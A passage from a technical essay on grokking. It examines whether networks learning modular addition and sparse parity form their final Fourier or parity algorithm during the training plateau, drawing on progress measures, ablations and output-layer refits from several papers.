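| Add any two numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Using only the last column loses little precision. It covers about 6,300 pairs, so the standard error for random guessing is 0.12 points, or about 0.17 if the network ignores the order of the inputs. But this control misses the case in the second row, where knowing how to add zero raises accuracy equally in both groups. Checking whether the newly correct answers cluster around particular numbers would catch that case.

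Another option is to use an operation in which the order of the inputs matters. Ignoring order would not have helped in Power and colleagues' division run, and validation accuracy stayed close to chance for a long time. That fits the mirror-pair explanation, but the run also lacked weight decay, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mirror pairs.

Subtraction is the closest comparison to addition, though it has a shortcut too. Hwang and Park note that subtraction has its own version of commutativity, since a − b equals (−b) − (−a). To use this, a network has to learn which symbol stands for the negative of which, so it can't benefit just by ignoring position. The comparison is informative only for networks that share embeddings between the two positions. If the two numbers have separate input weights, subtraction is just addition with the second number's symbols renamed, so the two tasks will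 be equally hard for the network.

Researchers can get a baseline for memorisation by training the same network on the same pairs with the answers randomly reassigned, so that there is no rule to find. Test accuracy on the original answers then shows the level that memorisation and chance can produce, including any tendency to fall below 1/p. Power and colleagues describe a similar case, the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, as effectively random to such a network. Their networks did not generalise on it even with 95% of the table for training.

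Ordinary shuffling destroys commutativity along with every other regularity, so it can't show how much of a gain comes from mirror pairs. A better version would give both orders of each mirror pair the same random answer, and use the same table for training and testing. The only regularity the network could use would then be that order doesn't matter. If accuracy rises to 8% on both this table and real addition, the early gain is no evidence that the network has learned anything specific to addition. If accuracy rises further on real addition, including on unmirrored pairs, the network has probably found some of the structure of addition, though it could still be using associativity in scattered cases rather than beginning to learn the final algorithm.

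## What it means to have learned the algorithm

Premise 3 is that the structure behind an early gain in test accuracy is the algorithm the network uses at the end of training. Checking this requires knowing what that algorithm is and what counts as having learned it. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in detail for the one-layer transformer in their modulo 113 run.

### Adding with waves

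We can place the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full turns made in counting from 0 to p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Full turns don't change a position on the circle, so a sum and its remainder after division by p have the same position.

The network does this as follows:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
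2. The middle layers combine these using two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. The scores for several frequencies add up to the logit of c.

Step 2 is the hard one because the network has to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can do this because it multiplies the information from each position by a weight that also depends on the input. In two of the network's four attention heads, the weights and the information are mostly waves of the same frequency, so their product contains terms like cos(wa)cos(wb).

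Here is 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, so that each number is 72° further round the circle. The number 3 is at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81 and a sine of −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59. That is the point at 144°, two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2. These are the scores for each answer, with a second frequency added:

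| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score for k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score. Using both increases its lead over the best wrong answer from 0.69 to 2.5, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other.

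### Evidence that the trained network does this

Waves can solve the task. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives a formula for cosine weights that make a wide enough two-layer network add perfectly without training. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that this does not imply that training must find such a solution. Evidence that training does find one has to come from trained networks.

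Of the 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, only six had a substantial presence in the embedding of Nanda and colleagues' network. The later layers made significant use of only five, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues approximated all the logits, 113 for each of the 12,769 pairs, by a sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with one adjustable coefficient per frequency. This approximation explained 95% of the variance. They also found the ten combinations of hidden neurons that the output layer uses. A single wave in a + b explained 93–98% of the variance of each combination.

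A formula can explain much of the variance in a network's logits and still be wrong. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined a similar network one frequency at a time. Nanda and colleagues' formula explained about 75% of the variance in the logits, while a different formula explained 99%.

Removing parts of the computation is a stronger test. A network with no preference between the 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73.

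| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with the five-term formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten combinations that the output layer reads | 5.27 |

Removing any single key frequency also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Nanda and colleagues repeated the main test on four more networks that differed only in their random seed. Each had its own set of three or four key frequencies. Removing these raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else instead lowered the loss by about 70%.

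The improvement matters as much as the damage. Replacing the logits with the formula made the answers better, so what the formula left out was mostly noise. If the formula were only a rough summary of some other computation, the answers should have become worse. This is about as convincing as such evidence gets for the finished network.

### Why part of the circuit adds little accuracy

Suppose that only the frequency 14 has formed, with an amplitude of 1. The right answer scores 1. An answer that is off by 8 scores almost as much, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full 113, so the wave is nearly back at its peak. The right answer's lead over its closest rivals is

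$$1 - \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{113}\right) \approx 0.0015.$$

Because 113 is prime, the lead is the same for every frequency, and only the identity of the rivals changes.

Without noise, this tiny lead gives 100% accuracy, although the loss would be 3.96, not much better than giving every answer the same probability. With random noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to every logit, the right answer scores higher than each of its two closest competitors just 54% of the time.

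Using more frequencies helps because each one scores different wrong answers almost as highly as the correct one. For an answer that is off by 8, frequency 14 contributes 0.998 but frequency 35 contributes −0.990, so the two almost cancel. The table adds some of the network's key frequencies one at a time, each with an amplitude of 1. The last column estimates test accuracy when every logit also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, roughly what a strong memorising component might add.

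| Frequencies | Right answer's score | Best wrong answer's score | Lead | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 | 1.7% |
| 14 and 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 | 3% |
| 14, 35 and 52 | 3 | 2.47 | 0.53 | 5% |
| All five | 5 | 2.59 | 2.4 | 14% |

A real but partial Fourier circuit could therefore produce the kind of slow early gain that the argument starts from. Chance accuracy is 0.9%, and one weak wave is enough to double it. At this noise level, even all five frequencies together give only 14% accuracy. A gain from this source would support the weak reading, but an accuracy of 1.7% or 5% could equally come from mirror pairs or from having learned to add zero.

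The pattern of errors might distinguish these explanations. If the network uses only frequency 14, its wrong answers should often be off by 8 or 16, and seldom by 4, where the wave is lowest. Mirror pairs don't produce this pattern.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem which implies that, for modulus 113, four frequencies chosen at random give a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time. The paper also reports that in trained networks of several kinds, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks rarely used a single frequency, and did so only with unusual training settings.

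Some networks use every available frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks modulo 23 in which each neuron used one frequency and the neurons together covered all 11. They describe the result as a majority vote because each neuron's contribution is noisy but most of the noise cancels. In their idealised network, the remaining noise forms false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 3 + 4, the output would be highest at 7, with 6 and 8 tied for second. With the same number of neurons, using fewer frequencies gave the right answer a smaller lead.

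### Four meanings of "learned"

A claim that a network has learned the Fourier algorithm could mean any of these:

- **Presence:** the weights contain the waves, with the right relations between them.
- **Sufficiency:** the waves give good answers when a researcher isolates them from the rest of the network.
- **Reliance:** the network uses the waves on its training examples, so that removing them makes its training loss worse.
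- **Control:** the waves determine the network's answers on unseen inputs.

Nanda and colleagues' finished network passes on all of them. During the plateau they can come apart.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, supplied part of the structure by putting sine and cosine features in the embeddings of transformers before training them on addition modulo 113. Without weight decay, none exceeded 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs. With weight decay, eight of ten did, after about 28,500 epochs on average. Of ten networks with weight decay but random initial embeddings, only two did. Having these features in the embedding evidently helps, but the later layers still have to learn to combine them, and a search of the embedding alone would have found the features before training began.

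Swaroop gives the clearest case of sufficiency without control. Besides the freshly fitted networks described earlier, he trained networks on data with 30% of the labels wrong. At the end of training, these networks got 0.40% of validation pairs right, which is below chance. When he rebuilt them from ideal waves, as he had the others, their accuracy was 95.8%.

That number partly reflects the rebuilding procedure itself. Swaroop also built networks from scratch, using random phases (the positions of the waves' peaks) and making each neuron's output phase equal the sum of its two input phases. With 256 neurons, the same number as in the trained networks, these scored 98.5%. So the rebuilding procedure, which supplies clean waveforms and equal amplitudes, needs very little from the trained network beyond that relation between phases. When Swaroop kept the amplitudes and biases the networks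 had learned, accuracy for the freshly fitted networks fell from 67–86% to 37–63%, depending on the share of wrong labels. That is still far above chance, so these networks had learned something important early on. But they hadn't yet learned suitable amplitudes, which counts against the strong reading.

The test can also give a low score to a network that has learned the algorithm. When Swaroop used tanh, a different activation function for the neurons, the trained networks reached 99.6% validation accuracy, but their rebuilt versions scored only 0.8%. The phases followed a slightly different relation, which the procedure didn't allow for. A low score after isolation may therefore mean only that the researcher isolated the wrong thing.

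Reliance and control can differ because the memorising component affects training and test pairs differently. Suppose that the circuit gives the right answer a margin of 2.4 over each of two wrong answers. On a training pair, the memorising component adds 2 to the right answer, which raises the margin to 4.4. Removing the circuit would cut the margin to 2 and raise the loss about tenfold, so the network relies on the circuit. On a test pair, the memorising component might instead add 4 to one of the wrong answers. The margin would then be −1.6, and the network would get the pair wrong even though the circuit is just as strong. Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss measures reliance and their restricted loss measures sufficiency, and both changed during the plateau while test loss stayed flat.

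Test accuracy bears directly only on control. If it is flat, the algorithm may still be present, sufficient and in use on the training set. If it rises, something is determining more of the answers on unseen inputs, but that may not be the algorithm. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a network trained on 75% of the table modulo 23 memorised its training data and then answered the mirrors of training pairs correctly, which should be nearly three quarters of the test set, while failing completely on other test pairs. Its weights already held a rough, noisy version of the Fourier solution, so the algorithm could be present and test accuracy high without one explaining the other.

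Premise 3 therefore needs a test of whether the waves produce the early gain. A researcher could take a checkpoint from the plateau, remove the key frequencies from its logits, and see which of its correct test answers change. If the early gain disappears, especially on pairs without a mirror in the training set, the waves were probably producing it. If the gain survives, something else produced it, even if the weights contain a lot of wave structure.

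### More than one algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network could lead it to learn a different algorithm, so the assumption above that there is only one to look for may not hold. They call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock. They found another, the Pizza, in transformers with fixed attention weights, which make it harder to multiply two inputs.

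The Pizza also starts by placing a and b on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line, as if working out which slice of a pizza the point is on. The score for answer c becomes

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is a weakness when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and all the scores shrink towards zero. Zhong and colleagues showed this by keeping only some of a trained network's circles. With one circle, a Pizza network modulo 59 got 32.8% of pairs right overall, and none at certain values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles got 100%. A half-formed Pizza would therefore produce early gains concentrated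 at particular values of a − b.

Many networks fit neither description. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for circularity, and among those with two to four layers, only 6–12% did. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of their workings unexplained. Such a network answers every unseen problem correctly, yet it might fail a test for "the" algorithm.

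Researchers dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. McCracken and colleagues treat both as versions of one general method, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the network combines the results. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in trained networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found the same disc-shaped pattern in the supposed Clock as in the Pizza, and they conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, doesn't occur naturally in practice.

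That conclusion concerns the middle of the network. At the output, the two algorithms do seem to differ, since the right answer's logit depends strongly on a − b in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network and much less in their Clock network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* applied their measure of this dependence to networks trained modulo 31 with several learning rules, and all of them resembled the Clock network. But to recover 95% of full test accuracy, the networks trained by ordinary backpropagation needed 6.7 frequencies on average, while those trained with an alternative rule called DFC needed 9.3. Two networks can share an algorithm at one level of description and differ at another, so anyone who claims that the algorithm was present early should specify the level.

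A claim that a network has not learned the algorithm should also state how the researcher looked for it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* shows that networks learn multiplication modulo a prime with the same kind of waves they use for addition, but over a reordered list of numbers. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in that list, counting from 0 and wrapping around at the end. The weights are periodic in this order but look irregular in the usual one, so a researcher who looked for waves across 1, 2, 3, 4 could miss a fully formed algorithm.

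## Measuring the algorithm's formation inside the network

Test accuracy can stay flat while a circuit forms, and it can rise for unrelated reasons, so researchers have to examine the weights or decompose the network's output to find out when the algorithm forms. They do this with progress measures, which change smoothly as a mechanism forms, before behaviour changes. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, using a task that gives no credit for a nearly correct guess.

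### Sparse parity

Each input is a row of n bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of these bits, and the network has to learn which ones. With 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. If the right set is bits 1, 2 and 3, a guess of 1, 2 and 4 gives the right label only when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which happens half the time. So a guess with two of the three bits right does no better than chance. This task has no equivalent of the mirror pairs in modular addition.

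Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on small versions of the task with up to 30 bits. Every kind could solve it with a suitable learning rate, and nearly all went through a long plateau before the error fell rapidly. In most of these experiments every training example was new, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise.

If training found the right weights by random search, some runs should have got lucky and finished early, but none of a million did. The time a run took also depended mainly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it then saw. Both results are evidence against random search, even though a plateau like this suggests it.

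This happens because the gradient favours the right bits from the beginning. Suppose the input has five bits, the label is the product of the first two, and we train a single neuron that starts with a weight of 1 on every bit. The neuron outputs the sum of the bits when it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the loss is lower when the output agrees with the label. The gradient's average push on each weight is the average of label × bit over all inputs, counting only those whose sum is positive.

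- For bit 1, label × bit is just bit 2. In inputs with a positive sum, bit 2 is more often +1 than −1, and the average comes to 0.1875.
- For bit 3, label × bit is the product of bits 1, 2 and 3, and the average is −0.0625.

The first step therefore raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the other three. These averages are Fourier coefficients, because products of bits play the same role for functions of bits as waves do in modular addition. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between them, here 0.125, a Fourier gap. A single neuron of this kind can't compute the parity, so its accuracy would never reveal the gap.

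The paper's main theorem extends this to a two-layer network. The network learns the parity to any desired accuracy if k is even, the starting weights have a particular form, and each training step uses a batch of roughly nᵏ examples. With batches that large, the right bits stand out after a single step, so the theorem shows where the signal comes from but doesn't explain a long plateau.

### Why the plateau lasts

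For the plateau, Barak and colleagues analyse a simpler network. It divides the bits into k groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, the average gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other two relevant weights. All three therefore follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t},$$

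where t = 1 is the time at which w would become infinite. The average gradient on every irrelevant weight is zero, so those weights stay at 1. These are the results if each group has 1,001 bits:

| Time t | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.001% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.006% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.8% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 55% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.8% |

Accuracy stays below 51% for about the first 91% of the time. This share approaches 100% as the number of bits per group grows, according to the theorem for this network.

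The relevant weights grow throughout the run. They double to 2 in the first half, while accuracy barely moves, but they must reach about 100 before the network is right nearly all the time. In this model, the weak reading of the argument is true because the algorithm is forming during the plateau, but the strong reading is false because most of the algorithm's growth comes at the end, when accuracy is rising too.

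An appendix to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) defines a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps predict how much longer training will take. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is loose. For example, it would include the number of sets checked so far by a program that checks every possible set in a fixed order.

They plot the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Training pushes a relevant weight in the same direction at every step, but moves an irrelevant one randomly in both directions. If the push is 0.01 per step and the random movement has a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, each changes a weight by about 1 after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the push has changed it by 100 and the random movement by only about 10. In their experiments, the measure clearly differed from what random movement alone would produce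 while loss and accuracy still looked flat. It can also be computed without knowing which bits are relevant, an advantage that the measures for modular addition mostly lack.

Barak and colleagues also trained networks with weight decay on small, fixed sets of examples and reliably saw grokking. But their experiments with fresh data show that a network can make hidden progress during a plateau even when there is no fixed training set to memorise.

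### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They first reverse-engineered the finished network, then turned its algorithm into measures that they could apply to earlier checkpoints. For addition modulo 113, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the saved network on all 12,769 pairs and record its 113 logits for each. This includes the test pairs, though not their answers.
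2. For each possible answer, arrange the logits in a 113 × 113 grid and rewrite the grid as a sum of waves in a and b. This is a two-dimensional Fourier transform, and it loses no information.
3. For restricted loss, keep the constant term and the terms that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies, and set everything else to zero. There are 20 such terms, four for each frequency. For excluded loss, delete the key-frequency terms and keep the rest.
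4. Turn the waves back into logits and compute the cross-entropy.

Excluded loss measures how badly the network does on the training pairs without the waves. A network in the plateau gets these pairs right whatever method it uses, so removing the waves tests whether it relies on them. A high excluded loss means that its training performance does. Restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the waves. It can use training or test pairs, and in Nanda's measurements the two gave almost identical curves.

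The method relies on memorised answers being spread thinly over thousands of waves. A pure lookup table that gives the right answer a logit of 20 on training pairs, and every other answer a logit of 0, has a training loss of about 0.0000002. Deleting the key frequencies less than doubles that loss. Deleting them from four of Nanda and colleagues' finished networks raised the loss above that of a network with no preference between answers. Excluded loss therefore clearly distinguishes the lookup table from the finished networks.

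Restricted loss distinguishes a memorised table from the algorithm less cleanly. Keeping only waves in a + b is much like averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum. About 30% of those pairs are training pairs, for which the table has stored the right answer, so the average slightly favours the right answer on test pairs too. The table's restricted loss would be about 4.2, compared with 4.73 if it had no preference among the answers. That drop is small, but restricted *accuracy* would be high even though the table can't add, because the right answer needs only a tiny lead to count as correct.

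### The three phases of the main run

Nanda and colleagues tracked these two losses through their modulo 113 run, along with two simpler quantities, the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient here measures how unequally the weights are divided among frequencies. It would be 0 if all 56 frequencies were equally strong and 0.91 if five equally strong frequencies held all the weight.

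| | Memorisation (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (to 9,400) | Cleanup (to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls with training loss | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

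In the first phase, deleting the key frequencies does little harm, so the network is fitting its training data without them. In the second, training loss hardly changes but excluded loss climbs, so the network still fits the training data but increasingly depends on the key frequencies to do so.

The falling weights suggest that weight decay is the cause. Weight decay favours whichever solution reaches a given training loss with smaller weights, and using the waves takes smaller weights than storing thousands of answers. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise and the network did not grok, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the circuit never formed. That comparison makes it more likely that excluded loss tracks something the network needs to generalise.

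Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. Memorisation finished at around epoch 1,400 in all of them, but the later phases came at different times.

Fourier sparsity is the least dependable of these measures because it can miss networks that have generalised. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. The ones that generalised reached at least 99.6% test accuracy, but their embeddings were much less sparse, with Gini coefficients of only about 0.2, compared with 0.55 to 0.8 in the networks trained with weight decay.

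Together, the measures are strong evidence against the idea that the network searches at random until it happens to find the solution. They support the weak reading well, but the strong reading needs more evidence, because a measure that starts to change early may still have most of its change ahead.

### Was the circuit finished before grokking?

Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms well before grokking, and excluded loss is the best evidence for that. It rises through the plateau and levels off when cleanup begins, as expected if the network has finished switching to the waves by then. But excluded loss can also level off because the remaining logits contain almost no useful information about the answers. After that, it won't rise much further even if the waves keep getting stronger or more precise.

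Other measures suggest that the circuit was still changing. Restricted loss, which directly tracks the quality of the waves, bends when grokking begins and keeps falling throughout cleanup. The Gini coefficient rises mostly during cleanup. The coefficients of the five waves in the logits also start to change at a different rate when a new phase begins.

Nanda's earlier dating of the run, from 2022, supports the strong reading less than the paper does. Nanda placed the generalising circuit's rapid development at epochs 8,000 to 12,000 and the removal of memorised answers at epochs 9,000 to 13,000. On that account, the circuit's fastest improvement came only slightly before the improvement in test loss, and the two overlapped for about 3,000 epochs. The paper's name for epochs 1,400 to 9,400, "circuit formation", makes it easy to assume that formation ended at epoch 9,400.

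Restricted loss would also fall sharply if the waves were already complete and only their amplitude were growing. If all five waves have the same amplitude, the finished network's restricted loss of 0.00000007 requires an amplitude of about 7. At half that amplitude, the network would still get every answer right, but its restricted loss would be at least 0.0004, several thousand times higher.

The waves' amplitude matters, though, when a memorising component is adding noise. The network's answer to a test pair depends on how large a lead the waves give the correct answer relative to the noise, so doubling the waves' amplitude helps exactly as much as halving the noise. If the waves were still growing when test accuracy rose, the circuit's growth contributed to the rise, and it isn't accurate to say that cleanup merely uncovered a finished circuit.

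Restricted accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because keeping only the key frequencies would also give high accuracy to a network that had only memorised, as the lookup table above shows. Nanda and colleagues report that this operation improves accuracy during training, and they conclude that the network learns to generalise before it removes the noise. Restricted loss is more reliable. The best test of the strong reading would be when restricted loss first becomes low in absolute terms, rather than when it starts to fall. A restricted loss of 0.07 guarantees that the key frequencies alone are enough for about 90% accuracy. If the loss reached that level thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose, something close to the strong reading would hold.

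The modulo 113 run from 575-lab shows in more detail when the waves form. 575-lab saved a checkpoint every 100 epochs and tracked the four frequencies the network ended up using. For each frequency, it measured how cleanly the embedding arranged the numbers in a circle and how much of the embedding's variance the frequency accounted for. Test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017.

| Frequency | Share of variance at epoch 1,000 | Share when test accuracy rose | Share at the end | Clean circle from epoch |
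|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 4,100 |
| 21 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 8,400 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 9,600 |
| 26 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10,300 |

One circle was clean less than halfway through the wait, which is good evidence for hidden progress. The others became clean one after another, the last only after test accuracy had passed 90%. The four frequencies together held 54% of the variance at that point and 92% at the end. Part of this increase must come from weight decay shrinking everything else, which raises the frequencies' share even if they stay the same size. The embedding is also only the first step of the algorithm. Still, only one of the four circles was clean at epoch 8,000, so the network did not yet have a complete circuit obscured by noise. The embedding did not change notably after epoch 15,000.

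### The hindsight problem

Restricted and excluded loss both require a list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. That list isn't available during the plateau. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and a frequency that grows early may later fade. In 575-lab's run, frequency 6 had grown to 2.8% of the variance by epoch 9,000 but fell to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. Frequency 25 reached 7% around epoch 12,000 and then also faded.

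Training the network once to find the frequencies and again to watch them wouldn't reliably work either. An earlier 575-lab run had the same settings, random seed and data split, but ended with five frequencies, including frequency 6, instead of four. 575-lab attributes the difference to tiny rounding errors on the graphics processor, which grew over 40,000 steps.

Choosing the frequencies after training also makes the measure look better than it is. Anyone who picks the frequencies that ended up strongest will find that they grew during training. This selection may partly explain why a restricted loss curve falls so early and smoothly.

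The problem has partial solutions. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. This requires no list, and they report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. That is reassuring about their main result, but the method still assumes that the network will use waves, which they knew only because they had already taken a finished network apart. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoid that assumption too, by fitting a new output layer to the network's features using only training pairs. A researcher who knows the correct rule in advance doesn't need a finished network. For example, Lin and Wang could define both losses directly for a parity task because its correct answers form a fixed checkerboard.

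Even so, each of these losses is specific to one task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out that the measures for sparse parity, modular addition and group composition all rely on the algebra of their task. Most tasks have no algebra that can be used this way, and Nanda and colleagues say that even their small network took considerable manual effort to analyse.

Hindsight can also affect the timing. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) gives lead times for 29 transformer runs that grokked. On average, restricted loss was halfway through its fall 1,966 steps before grokking, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise 1,026 steps before. The spread was large, about 650 steps for each. Both measures therefore usually move before grokking, but the halfway point depends on the curve's final value, so it is unknown until the run is over. The analysis also began only 3,000 steps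 before grokking, so it could not have detected a longer lead. It computed both losses on training pairs, where a memorised right answer contributes a little to every frequency.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same criticism of the field as a whole. In nearly all demonstrations that internal changes come before changes in behaviour, researchers start from a finished mechanism and work backwards through saved checkpoints. To forecast a change, they would have to name the measure, the threshold and the expected date during the run.

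Such a forecast would require a known law for how the network changes, as in the simplified parity network. There, 1/w falls in a straight line to zero, where w is the relevant weight, so two measurements during the plateau would be enough to calculate when it ends. Nanda and colleagues have no comparable law for modular addition and say they cannot predict when the change will come. In all five of their main runs, memorisation ended at about the same epoch, but grokking began at different epochs. A falling restricted loss in the middle of the plateau would have shown that the waves were forming, but not whether 1,000 or 10,000 epochs of the plateau remained.

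## Why the network's answers lag behind its features

A network's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, called its features, and the output layer turns those features into logits. The features may be good enough to produce the right answers long before the output layer learns to use them correctly. A network in its plateau would then have learned more than its test accuracy shows, but not the whole algorithm, because the output layer performs the algorithm's last step.

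### Refitting the output layer

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured this lag with a refit, a new output layer that they fitted to the network's features using only the training pairs. Let h(x) be the features for a pair x. Let t(x) be the target, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer, with 1/p subtracted from each. The refit is the matrix B that minimises

$$\sum_{x \in \text{training set}} \lVert B^\top h(x) - t(x) \rVert^2 + \tau \lVert B \rVert^2 .$$

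The first term measures how far the new outputs are from the targets. The second penalizes large weights, with a strength τ that the researchers chose in advance. The problem has an exact solution, so the refit needs no gradual training. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan scored the refit on the test pairs but never put it into the network.

They did this throughout their 20 modulo 31 runs, including the window in which test accuracy rose while training loss stayed nearly flat. The refit reached 90% by update 6,500 in every run. The networks first reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, more than 3,000 updates later. Early in the window, when the training loss was still rising slowly, the refit passed 70% but no network got above 5.7%.

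Mirror pairs, such as a + b and b + a, could explain part of the refit's early success. These networks trained on 80% of the table, so a refit that only treated mirror pairs alike would get about 78% of test pairs right, which is enough to reach the 70% mark but not the 90% mark.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan split the features into an addition part, which depends only on the sum a + b, and a remainder. Over the window, the squared size of the addition part grew by 22–31%, while that of the features as a whole fell by about four fifths. The addition part's share rose from 2% to 12%, mostly because the remainder shrank. A random pattern over the table would have a share of about 3% on average, so the initial 2% isn't a sign of hidden structure. It is hard to tell how much of the refit's improvement came from better features and how much from smaller ones, because τ stayed fixed while the features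 shrank.

These runs show that a long lag can occur, but they give little evidence of how often it does. The optimiser was unusual: it took fixed-length steps that changed the hidden layer's weights by the same amount in every direction in which the gradient acts. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also had to search for settings that worked. A first search of 96 runs modulo 17 found none, and they chose the modulo 31 settings from 12 candidates using a rule that took test accuracy into account. The 20 reported runs were new, so the result didn't come from picking lucky runs.

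The paper also proves two theorems about networks with one hidden layer. In the first, test accuracy rises from zero to 100% while the training loss stays within about 0.02 of log p, the loss of a network that gives every answer equal probability. This theorem uses a specially designed training set and does not establish whether the refit or the network improves first. The second theorem shows that, for large enough primes and a training set of a random 80% of the table, the refit is accurate from the first update, while the network becomes accurate only at the last one.

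Both theorems start from weights that the researchers constructed, and neither shows that training from random weights leads to similar ones. The second also requires p²(p − 1)² hidden neurons, or about 102 million for p = 101, while the networks in the experiment had 512. More importantly, the starting features in the second theorem can already express every possible function on the table. The refit improves because ridge regression picks a better combination of these features, even though they can't express anything new. High refit accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the features have learned the algorithm.

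### When the refit comes second

In transformers, the order can be reversed. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained ten one-block transformers on 20% of the table modulo 113. In every run, the refit reached 50% test accuracy later than the network did, with a median delay of about 1,200 updates. The refit gives equal weight to all 56 frequencies, but at that point the transformers' features carried only 7 to 13 of them.

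When the researchers restricted the refit to the eight frequencies with the most energy on the training pairs, it led the network by a median of about 700 updates. The network's own logits led by about as much when restricted to the same frequencies. In these transformers, then, the existing output layer was already using these frequencies well, and the network's answers lagged because memorised terms obscured the result.

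A refit can also fail completely even when the features contain everything it needs. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) describes an experiment that trained only the output layer, on fixed features. The network generalised perfectly with 1,089 features switched on, but failed to generalise with all 4,225, which included those 1,089. In the worst case test accuracy never exceeded 6.6%, and more training would not have helped, because the solution that training was approaching did not generalise. A low refit score is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm is missing.

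### Features and output layer at different speeds

*Two Speeds of Learning* reports a similar lag with more ordinary training. The paper covers addition modulo 113, composing permutations of five objects, and a parity task with three relevant bits out of 40. Its main measure needs no knowledge of the task's algebra:

1. Group the features by the right answer, so that all pairs with the same sum are together.
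2. Project the features onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions.
3. Check whether a flat boundary can still separate one group from another.
4. Find roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time.

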